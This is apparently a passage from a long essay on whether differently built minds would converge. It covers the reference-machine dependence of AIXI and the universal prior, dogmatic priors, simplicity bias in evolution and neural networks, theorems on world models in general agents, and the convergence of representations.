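The standard defence of the universal prior is the invariance theorem. Take two universal machines, U and V. Someone can write an interpreter for V that runs on U, meaning a program that reads any program for V and does what V would have done with it. If we put this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for an object x, we get a U-program for x. So the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on V plus the length of the interpreter. The same holds with the machines exchanged, which gives a constant c such that

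$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

The constant is the length of the longer interpreter. It depends on the two machines but not on x, so it matters less as objects become more complex.

Two universal machines can give the same string very different prior probabilities. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller imagines recording the results of a million coin tosses as a string. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly gives this string a prior probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Müller then defines a second machine that prints the string when its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with a 1, the second machine runs the rest of it as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half.

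For prediction, the theorem still provides a useful guarantee. Suppose a sequence of zeros and ones follows a deterministic rule, and a learner always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true rule has a K-bit program, it starts with a weight of 2 to the power −K and never loses any of it, so the learner can make at most K mistakes. If the rule takes 20 bits on one machine and 120 on another, the limit is 20 mistakes with the first and 120 with the second, a negligible difference over a million predictions. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that there is no useful guarantee if the program's length in bits exceeds the number of predictions the learner will ever make.

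In the short run, learners with different universal machines can disagree about very simple cases. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) considers a learner that has seen ten zeros in a row. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a sufficiently unusual universal machine, the program that switches to ones is shorter, so a learner using that machine will expect a one next.

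Neth connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. "Green" seems simpler to us because we have a word for it, and a creature with a basic word for grue might find "grue" simpler. Neth accepts that, with enough data, all universal priors will almost surely come to agree, but nobody can say how much data is enough without knowing which machines the learners have.

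### Why the theorem does not rescue action

In the original two-button world, the agent pressed left first because the left-button hypothesis was two bits shorter. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, it would press right first. The difference does no lasting harm here, because one press of either button reveals which hypothesis is true, and the agent then behaves the same way on both machines.

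Other rewards can make the disagreement permanent. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.2. The agent assigns a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that pressing the right button ends all reward forever, and 0.1 to the only alternative, that the right button gives a reward of 1 every time. With n presses remaining, the expected total reward is 0.2n from the left button and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × n, or 0.1n, from the right. The left button is better for any n, so the agent presses left.

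The left button gives a reward of 0.2 under both hypotheses, so pressing it leaves their weights unchanged. The agent then faces the same choice and makes it the same way, so it never tests the right button or learns what it does. In the table, the right button actually gives a reward of 1, and only the agent's starting weights vary.

| Weight on "right ends all reward" | Expected reward per step from right | Button the agent presses | Total after 1,000 presses |
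|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Right | 1,000 |
| 0.79 | 0.21 | Right | 1,000 |
| 0.81 | 0.19 | Left | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Left | 200 |

Two agents with starting weights of 0.79 and 0.81 would behave differently permanently. This could not happen if they only had to predict a sequence, because a predictor sees the correct answer even when it guesses wrong, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

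Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI itself can get stuck like this. They start with any universal prior and any computable policy, which they treat as a dogma. They then construct an environment that behaves as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the dogma, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. They mix this environment with the original prior. After rescaling, the environment has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original prior has a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is any small positive number.

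While the agent follows the dogma, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so no observation can move weight from one to the other. Rewards never exceed 1, and after a departure only the original part could still give any reward, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows the dogma whenever the expected value of doing so is more than ε. With ε at 0.1, the trap has a weight of about 0.91, close to the figure in the two-button example. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior in the full technical sense.

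One natural response to a bad prior is to blame a contrived reference machine and require a simple one. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's number of states and symbols, and they expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Requiring a simple machine excludes some bad priors. For example, Leike and Hutter describe a machine for an agent that lives for m cycles, on which the first m bits of each program scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all possible scramblings, every action leads to the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one to another. But the ordinary machine needs an m-bit interpreter to run on this one, which is long if the agent is long-lived.

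The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. For an ε of 0.1, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary one with an interpreter of about four bits. The interpreter for the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the dogma, and a dogma like "always press left" is very short. The constant in the invariance theorem can therefore be small even though the two agents behave differently forever. Leike and Hutter do not show that a machine with very few states would be dogmatic, so Legg and Hutter's expectation could still be right, but the invariance theorem does not support it.

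### No single ideal agent

AIXI still has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but Leike and Hutter show that for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which its Legg–Hutter score is arbitrarily close to the maximum. Conversely, an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its score is calculated using another. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no optimality result for it remains that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine.

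There is a different AIXI for each reference machine, and they need not behave alike. This is a serious problem for the idea that all capable minds approach one universal agent. Two species could both become more capable, each by the standard of its own reference machine, and one might explore everything while the other never tried an unfamiliar action. The idea holds only if capable minds share a reference machine, or at least have machines similar enough that they would judge the same risks worth taking.

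The descriptive claim excludes almost nothing unless it specifies the reference universal Turing machine. A creature that sits on a rock all its life does what AIXI would do under some universal prior, provided that sitting there brings a little reward. The Legg–Hutter score also needs an agreed machine, because changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

The damage has limits. Even a dogmatic AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, and in some settings the prior stops mattering. Leike and Hutter mention an agent that considers only worlds where it can see the full state and always recover from a mistake. If it also looks further and further ahead, its performance approaches the best possible. So minds from environments where mistakes can be undone have a better chance of converging on the same behaviour than minds for which one mistake can be fatal.

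Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter describe Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine. However, BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the formal criterion by walking into a trap, because its behaviour counts as optimal once nothing it does makes any difference. Natural selection would presumably eliminate an animal that explored like this. Caution about untested options therefore seems normal in mortal minds, and the sensible amount depends on a prior that they may not share.

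### The search for a natural machine

If one reference machine were more natural than the rest, all minds might have reason to use it. Müller looked for one on the assumption that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. In his coin-toss example, an unnatural machine can imitate an ordinary one after reading one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the unnatural one.

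He turned this into a random walk over all universal machines. Once a machine has read a random bit, it treats the rest of its program as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that machine. Each further random bit moves the walk again. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, these shares would provide natural weights, and strange machines would get very little weight.

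Müller proved that the walk never settles in this way. There is an infinite chain of machines, each of which leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches one, so the walk can follow the chain forever. He compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine in it imitates many slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do give stable weights, but one has to choose a set. Renaming all the outputs by a fixed computable rule turns any such set into another that works equally well but can give different answers.

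Müller illustrates renaming with a box of gas. A string of digits describing the gas could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and neither order is the correct one. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. An animal that finds its way by echoes and one that relies on sight would likewise encode the same cave differently. If a short program can translate between the two encodings, complexities will differ by only a few bits. That is reassuring for prediction but less so for action, because it takes so little to create a dogma.

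In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message then depends on the volume of the physical device that produces it. Özkural argues that this measure is objective and could eliminate some of the arbitrary constants, but acknowledges that it has the usual disadvantages of a low-level machine.

We share physics with every mind in our universe, so a prior based on it is a better candidate than one based on any programming language. But an outside observer could apply this standard to minds, which gives no reason to expect that minds apply it themselves. An animal needs to think about predators and seasons, which would take a vast amount of detail to specify in terms of particles. Someone would also have to show that the physical prior is not dogmatic. The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett raises the related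 problem that what software does depends on what interprets it.

### Learners with different blind spots

No real mind can use the universal prior exactly, because it is incomputable. Its defenders usually reply that a mind can approximate it. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, defenders reply that different universal priors converge. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge.

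The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Take any prior that a program can compute, and build a sequence as follows:

1. Write down a 0.
2. Calculate how probable the prior makes a 1 as the next digit, given the sequence so far.
3. If the probability is below one half, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
4. Return to step 2.

The sequence follows a computable rule, but a learner with this prior never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half. If the learner treats every digit as the toss of a fair coin, for example, the sequence is an endless row of zeros. Almost anyone else would spot the pattern, but this learner would still give the next zero a probability of one half, however many it had seen.

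Every computable learner has a blind spot of this kind, and two learners can have different ones. The theorem showing that universal priors converge then no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that such learners can move towards complete disagreement while observing the same data. Requiring all acceptable approximations to share the same blind spots would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, whom Neth discusses, also concluded that Putnam's argument still stands against Solomonoff's method.

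This result shows that lasting disagreement between humans and aliens is possible, but not that it is likely. If two learners both give some weight to the deterministic rule that generates their data, both will come to predict the data. In practice, agreement depends on how much their hypotheses overlap, which no general theorem can determine.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether simplicity explains the universal prior's success. The prior is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a computable set of weights, so it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

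A mind that keeps infinitely many hypotheses open must have some preference for short programs. The weights cannot add up to more than one, so at most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or more. Every program beyond some length must therefore get very little weight. But a mind could still rank the trillion shortest programs in any order, and a mortal creature might never need more than these.

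### No free lunch

A preference for simple hypotheses also helps only in a world with simple patterns. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as showing that, averaged over all possible target rules, every learner classifies new cases equally badly.

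Suppose an animal finds berries in eight colours, and each colour is either safe or poisonous. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for which colours are safe. The animal has tasted seven colours, and all were safe. Two rules fit this experience, one in which the eighth colour is safe and one in which it is poisonous. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, an animal would be right half the time whether it expected the eighth colour to be safe or poisonous.

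The usual reply is that our universe is not a uniform draw from all possible rules. Almost all possible rules look like noise. Fewer than one long string in 500 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string, because there are so few short programs. In a world drawn uniformly from all possibilities, past experience would be useless. Natural selection would not work there either, because traits that helped parents survive would be no more likely than others to help their offspring. Every evolved mind must therefore live in a world with patterns, and so must any machine that an evolved mind builds.

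So the theorems do not count against learning in general, but the reply does not fully justify AIXI's prior either. It shows that the world has patterns, but these might not be the patterns with the shortest programs on any particular machine. An animal in a stable niche needs only a bias that suits that niche.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about how general a mind can be. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence. He pointed out that many animals are better than humans at some tasks, and Briefly's *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?* quotes him as calling our sense of our own generality "simply an illusion", which he put down to the range of problems we can apprehend. Hassabis replied that LeCun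 was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* quotes Hassabis as writing that brains are "in fact extremely general".

Much of this disagreement is about words. The no-free-lunch theorems support LeCun to the extent that no learner can be good at every problem if all problems count equally. Hassabis needs only the weaker claim that brains can learn a wide range of the patterned problems that actually occur. AIXI is meant to be universal, while an evolved mind could at best be general in Hassabis's sense. LeCun's remark about the problems we can apprehend seems more important for judging other minds. If humans cannot notice some patterns, we will tend to overestimate our breadth and underestimate a species that is good at finding those patterns.

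### Evidence from evolution and neural networks

Humans like simple explanations, but this could be a peculiarity of our brains or culture. Evidence from systems that have neither is therefore useful.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, begin with monkeys at typewriters. On a keyboard with M keys, a monkey has one chance in M¹⁰⁰⁰ of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, however, a command of 21 characters can print "01" 500 times, and the chance of typing that command is one in M²¹. Random mutations resemble this second case, because development turns genes into physical forms by following rules. Simple forms should therefore appear far more often than complex ones, much as Minsky expected of any search. The prediction takes the form of an upper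 limit:

$$P(p) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(p) - b}$$

P(p) is the probability that a random set of genes produces the form p, and K̃(p) is a computable approximation to its Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the rules of development but not on p. The rules do not have to be capable of universal computation.

The researchers analysed 34,287 protein complexes, clusters of proteins that bind together. Among clusters of six proteins, the most common arrangements needed few distinct kinds of binding surface and were highly symmetrical. Natural selection could explain this if symmetrical clusters work better, so the researchers also simulated the evolution of flat shapes made of self-assembling tiles. They treated every shape of 16 tiles as equally fit. The 17 most symmetrical of the 13,079,255 such shapes make up about a millionth of the total, yet they accounted for about 30 per cent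 of the shapes on which the simulated populations settled. A sample of 100 million random genomes, with no selection, produced closely matching frequencies.

Johnston and colleagues found the same tendency in RNA. For molecules of 30 units, a structure's frequency among random sequences correlated at 0.71 with its frequency in a database of natural molecules. They also varied the 156 chemical parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle. The natural version had the simplest pattern over time of any they found, and was also the most likely to arise by chance. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the result to Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that imitate the development of a body. It notes that clear evidence from real developing bodies will be harder to get, because they are harder to study and there is less data.

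Mingard and colleagues looked for a similar bias in systems that learn. They used small neural networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions from inputs to answers. When they set a network's connection strengths at random 100 million times, simple functions came up exponentially more often than complex ones.

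They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other half. To test whether simplicity bias explained the networks' better results, the researchers weakened it by increasing the spread of the starting connection strengths. The altered networks did significantly worse on simple target functions, and every learner did badly on very complex ones.

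In the altered networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. This bias was not enough because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so a bias of 2⁻ᴷ makes every level of complexity about equally likely. With a slightly weaker bias, complex functions are together far more likely than simple ones. Mingard and colleagues found similar effects in networks that classify small images. This is good evidence that a useful bias towards simplicity can arise without anyone intending it, and that it can be about as strong as the universal prior's.

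### From simple outputs to prior beliefs

Johnston and colleagues' results concern the forms that evolution tends to produce, such as symmetrical proteins, which have no expectations. Evolution could produce a brain with a simple layout but complicated expectations. The results do make it more plausible that early minds on other planets would follow fairly simple rules of behaviour, if life there has something like genes and many different sets of genes lead to the same form.

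The evidence from neural networks is more directly relevant, because the functions they learn make predictions about new cases. Mingard and colleagues used how often random networks produce each function as a prior, applied Bayes' rule, and could predict fairly well how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be. But each trained network ends up with a single function, while AIXI keeps a weighted list of rivals. A network can therefore behave as though it had a simplicity prior without representing the belief that the world is simple. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a 2023 preprint of the study, left open whether the connections with Solomonoff's theory are "superficial or profound". The researchers also think that much of the recent progress in large AI models comes from biases other than simplicity.

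Complexity is relative in these experiments too. The researchers estimated it with a standard compression method, and other measures gave similar results, so the findings do not depend on that choice. But humans devised all of these measures, which give low complexity scores to patterns with obvious regularities such as repetition. An alien biochemistry would have its own rules of development, and the forms it produces easily might look complicated to us.

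A stronger bias toward simplicity is not always better. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have defeated engineers for decades, because such solutions often rely on superficial cues that fail in new situations. A designer could build this distrust into a machine, which might then start from quite different guesses than AIXI.

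Even minds that strongly preferred simple hypotheses could disagree about whether to press the right-hand button, because "pressing right ends all reward" is about as short a hypothesis as "pressing right always pays 1". What a creature expects from an untested option may depend more on what happened to its ancestors than on simplicity. If those that tried the button died, their surviving relatives could pass on a tendency to avoid it, and no descendant would find out whether the danger was still there. A species that evolved where trying new things was less dangerous might press the button straight away.

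## The world model: must a capable mind have one, and would it match ours?

Before AIXI presses a button, it works out what every hypothesis consistent with its observations predicts for each choice. A creature that can only press the right-hand button predicts nothing, but it still does well wherever that button brings reward. If a mind must be able to predict its world to become broadly capable, then every such mind has at least one part in common with AIXI. If minds in the same world must also arrive at the same predictions, a non-human mind's world model might overlap with ours.

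Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several kinds, including video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. In this section, a world model is any information inside an agent that could be used to predict the results of the agent's possible actions. An agent can have this information without consulting it step by step as AIXI does.

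### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that minds need models comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. A system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R, and together they determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if Z has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

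Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. In symbols, R = h(S) for some function h. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes causes one outcome and sometimes another. It could then shift towards whichever outcome is more common overall, which would lower the entropy. So a regulator that has already reached the minimum never does this.
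2. The regulator might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. This randomness achieves nothing, so the simplest regulator does without it.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose its response in one of them produces the usual outcome five times in six and a different one otherwise, so the outcome's entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the better response in that state, the entropy falls to zero.

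Conant and Ashby called the function h a model, and concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. But h can be a constant. If doing nothing gives the steadiest outcome, the best regulator does nothing whatever the state, which is not a model in any ordinary sense. The theorem also defines good regulation as steadiness rather than success, so a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would count as a good regulator. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

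In one of Conant and Ashby's own examples, icy air blows past a cow, and sensors in its skin trigger extra heat before its blood starts to cool. A fixed connection from skin to muscle could produce this excellent regulation without any representation of the weather.

Wentworth proposed conditions under which a regulator would have to store a model. The regulator receives information in two batches. It has to remember as little as possible of the first, and the second determines which task it faces. A traveller who studies a map and always goes to the same town needs to remember only one route, but one who learns the destination after the map is taken away has to remember everything that could matter for any destination. Wentworth proved that with a varied enough set of tasks, the smallest memory that allows the best decisions is equivalent to the probabilities a Bayesian would assign to all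 the states of the system.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the original theorem's generality but changed what counts as a model. They proved that whenever an agent can keep things within acceptable limits, an observer can assign beliefs to its internal states, and these beliefs will change consistently as the agent acts and senses. This covers a doorstop, to which an observer can assign the single unchanging belief that the world is in one of the states where the door stays put. It also covers a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model may be trivial and treat it as part of a stance the observer takes, much like Dennett's intentional stance. Their theorem therefore applies to every successful mind, but we can learn very little from it about any particular one.

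### General agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger result by requiring more of the agent, which must be able to pursue many different goals on request. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

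They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions;
- the chances of moving between states stay the same over time;
- the agent does not act at random;
- for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

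The theorem is that anyone who knows what this agent would do for each goal can work out how its environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate recovered from the agent. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are as follows.

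| Depth of goals (n) | Agent achieves at least this share of the best possible success rate | Largest error in P̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 90% | 0.075 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 90% | 0.0075 |
| 10,001 | 10% | 0.022 |

An agent that usually fails at very long tasks can therefore reveal more about its world than one that usually succeeds at shorter ones. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens one time in a thousand, the error in the first row could be almost 0.005, or five times the event's probability, so the agent may not know about the event at all.

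The method recovers the model from a series of choices that work like bets. Suppose a lever drops a berry with a probability of 0.7, which the agent has learned but the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: start with action a and then get at most r berries from ten pulls, or start with action b and then get more than r. The agent's first action shows which result it is trying for. The chance of at most six berries is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so an optimal agent starts with b for every r up to six and switches to a at seven. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls, the range would be about 0.01 wide. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

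The exception is an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices place no limits on the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. A frog that snaps at the nearer of two flies might know that this works better without knowing whether it works 90 per cent of the time or 20.

An experiment also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however much it was trained, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the recovered model's accuracy. The model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agent became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives. The result therefore seems to tolerate some violation of its assumptions, at least in small environments.

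*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption that the agent never acts at random, which matters because randomness can sometimes replace knowledge. For example, a quick randomised test can tell whether a number is prime using simpler mathematics than the corresponding method without randomness. Cifuentes proves that an agent cannot use randomness to avoid learning about its environment if it achieves more than half the best possible success rate, although the recovered model is less accurate. The paper also extends the result to agents that can handle a smaller range of goals, and to agents that cannot see the full state of their world.

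In these theorems, "contain" means that the information is in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table of stored actions, like the one in Leike's proof, would also contain a world model if it had an entry for every goal, because an observer could make the same bets with it. So the theorem supports the limit claim far more than the descriptive claim.

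An observer also needs an independent reason to think the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short of the required success rate, one can construct a different world in which its behaviour makes sense. Someone who mistook an incompetent alien for an expert could therefore infer a detailed but false model of the world from its behaviour.

### A universal agent without a world model

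In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that their agent, AIQI, can come close to optimal behaviour in a very wide class of environments without any explicit model of them. All earlier agents with comparable guarantees, including AIXI, were model-based. The result seems at first to contradict Richens and colleagues.

For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts the total reward it will go on to receive, with later rewards counting for less. It keeps a weighted mixture of rules for making this prediction, much as AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of environments, and updates the weights as rewards come in. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. AIQI is "model-free" in that it never predicts what it will see next or simulates a course of action. In the two-button world, AIXI considers hypotheses about how the buttons work,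 while AIQI only considers how much reward will follow each press.

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. AIXI lacks this guarantee because it can stop exploring too early, whereas AIQI never stops. But like BayesExp, AIQI can meet this standard by entering a trap. If one of two buttons ends all reward forever and AIQI acts at random 2 per cent of the time, it has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting that button on each press. Its chance of avoiding the button for 1,000 presses is at most about 1 in 23,000.

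The proof also requires AIQI's mixture to include the correct rule for predicting its own rewards. That rule depends on how AIQI will behave, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee handle this circularity with a known mathematical device, but no physical agent could use it.

The two results do not conflict, because they concern different abilities and different senses of "model". AIQI has one goal, to collect reward, whereas Richens and colleagues' agent must be ready for any of a large number of goals. Kim and Lee mean that AIQI does not build a model, while Richens and colleagues mean that an observer could recover one from their agent's choices. Suppose AIQI were in a small, fully visible world where each observation specified a new goal and AIQI received a reward for achieving it. If it became good enough at long goals, Cifuentes's theorem would apply, and an observer could recover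 a world model from AIQI even though it had never explicitly built one.

AIQI also shows what an agent loses by predicting only reward. Suppose it learns by watching an animal that always opens a gate and then turns left into a swamp, although there is an orchard to the right. AIQI would learn that opening the gate leads to little reward, which is true for that animal. An agent with a model could combine what it knew about the gate and the orchard into a plan it had never seen carried out. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail in this way when it learns from another policy's experience, even in cases where AIXI would succeed.

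A mind with a single aim and plenty of time can be highly capable without a world model in AIXI's sense. Animals are rarely in that position. They get hungry, thirsty and frightened at different times, and often have only one chance to escape danger. Richens and colleagues suggest that the need to succeed at new tasks on the first attempt could explain why world models evolved. Their theorem makes this plausible, but the goals in the proof can be hundreds of steps deep, and nobody has shown that many animals can handle similar goals.

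### Useful perception and true perception

If two agents met the theorem's conditions in the same environment, their models would have to roughly agree. With the figures in the third row of the table, each model would be within 0.0075 of the truth, so the two could differ by at most 0.015. But they would need to agree only about what follows what. Richens and colleagues point out that when two things always change together, an agent can pursue its goals perfectly well without knowing which causes the other. A creature that always sees smoke and fire appear at the same moment can predict both, and will notice what it doesn't know only if it meets one without the other.

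The theorem also assumes that the agents divide the world into the same states. *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015), by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman with Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash, argues that we should not expect this of evolved minds, because natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones. The paper compares perceptions to icons on a computer screen. A blue, rectangular icon helps its user open a file, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular. Hoffman's favourite example is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles. They apparently recognise females by a few simple cues, which worked well until people began discarding bottles.

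Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman tested the idea in 2010 with evolutionary games. Simulated animals compete for territories that contain different amounts of a resource, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common in the next generation. A simple version shows why accurate perception can lose. Each territory has between 0 and 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely. An animal can die of thirst or drown, so the payoff rises steadily from zero with no water to its maximum at 50 units, then falls back to zero at 100 units. An animal chooses between two territories but can sort territories into only two categories.

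One animal sees whether the water is low or high, which preserves the true order of the amounts. This doesn't help the animal, because low and high territories are equally good on average. Another sees whether the amount is middling (25 to 75) or extreme, and gets a higher payoff. In a dry season, however, more water might always be better, with the payoff equal to the amount.

| What the animal can distinguish | Average payoff when 50 is ideal | Average payoff when more is better |
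|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 25 | 62.5 |
| Middling or extreme | 31.25 | 50 |
| Four levels in order | 31.25 | 65.6 |

The last column illustrates the main criticism of Hoffman's argument. Perception tuned to one payoff fails when the payoff changes, while the animal that sees four levels in order does well in both seasons. Marlene Berke and colleagues made this case in 2022 with evolutionary simulations in which creatures with more varied goals evolved more accurate perception. Wentworth's traveller likewise has to remember the whole map because the destination could be anywhere.

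*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) responds to doubts about the generality of the games with a theorem. If an animal has N possible perceptions, the strategy that tracks payoffs does strictly better than the truthful one for at least (N − 3)/(N − 1) of all possible payoff functions and starting probabilities. For N = 100, this is about 98 per cent. But counting all payoff functions equally raises the same problem as the no-free-lunch theorems, because most of these functions look like noise, whereas in nature 51 units of water are usually about as good as 50. The truthful strategy in the proof is also odd, because it settles on the single most likely state of the world and ignores the rest. AIXI keeps every possibility and weighs the payoffs, so it would do at least as well as the payoff-tracking strategy.

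Hoffman goes further and suggests that space, time and physical objects may themselves be parts of our interface. The games cannot establish this, because they are set in a world with real amounts of water. A perception of "middling" water is also true, even if it leaves a lot out. The more modest conclusion, that specialists with different needs will notice different things, seems right. A tick and a bat in the same forest may notice very few of the same things, but two species that had to solve many kinds of problems there would both have reason to keep track of the trees.

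### Do artificial networks converge?

Researchers can use artificial neural networks to test whether separate learners form similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of reality, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a single deeper reality.

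To measure similarity between networks, Huh and colleagues gave about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten others that each network represented most similarly, then calculated the share that appeared on both a vision network's list and a language model's. Identical lists would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Lists from better language models overlapped more with those from the vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or between one and two shared items out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates weak alignment or strong alignment with a lot of noise.

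In the 2025 paper *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the numerical codes that one text model gives to documents into those of another, without any matching pairs to learn from. The translations reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct codes, where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction. This would hardly be possible unless the two sets of codes had a similar overall shape. But both models had learned from text, so the result provides little evidence about learners with different senses.

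The main critique is that some of the measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even if the networks have nothing in common, which could make growth look like convergence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) reports that when Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for size, the evidence for global convergence, meaning agreement about distances across the whole representation, became much weaker. The networks still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call the idea that networks converge on these local relationships the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

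Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, also see parallels with brains, such as similarities between vision networks and the human visual system. They note that language models learn to represent the nested structure of sentences from strings of words alone, without being given a grammar. They think systems so unlike brains are useful to linguists because such systems show other ways a learner could acquire this structure.

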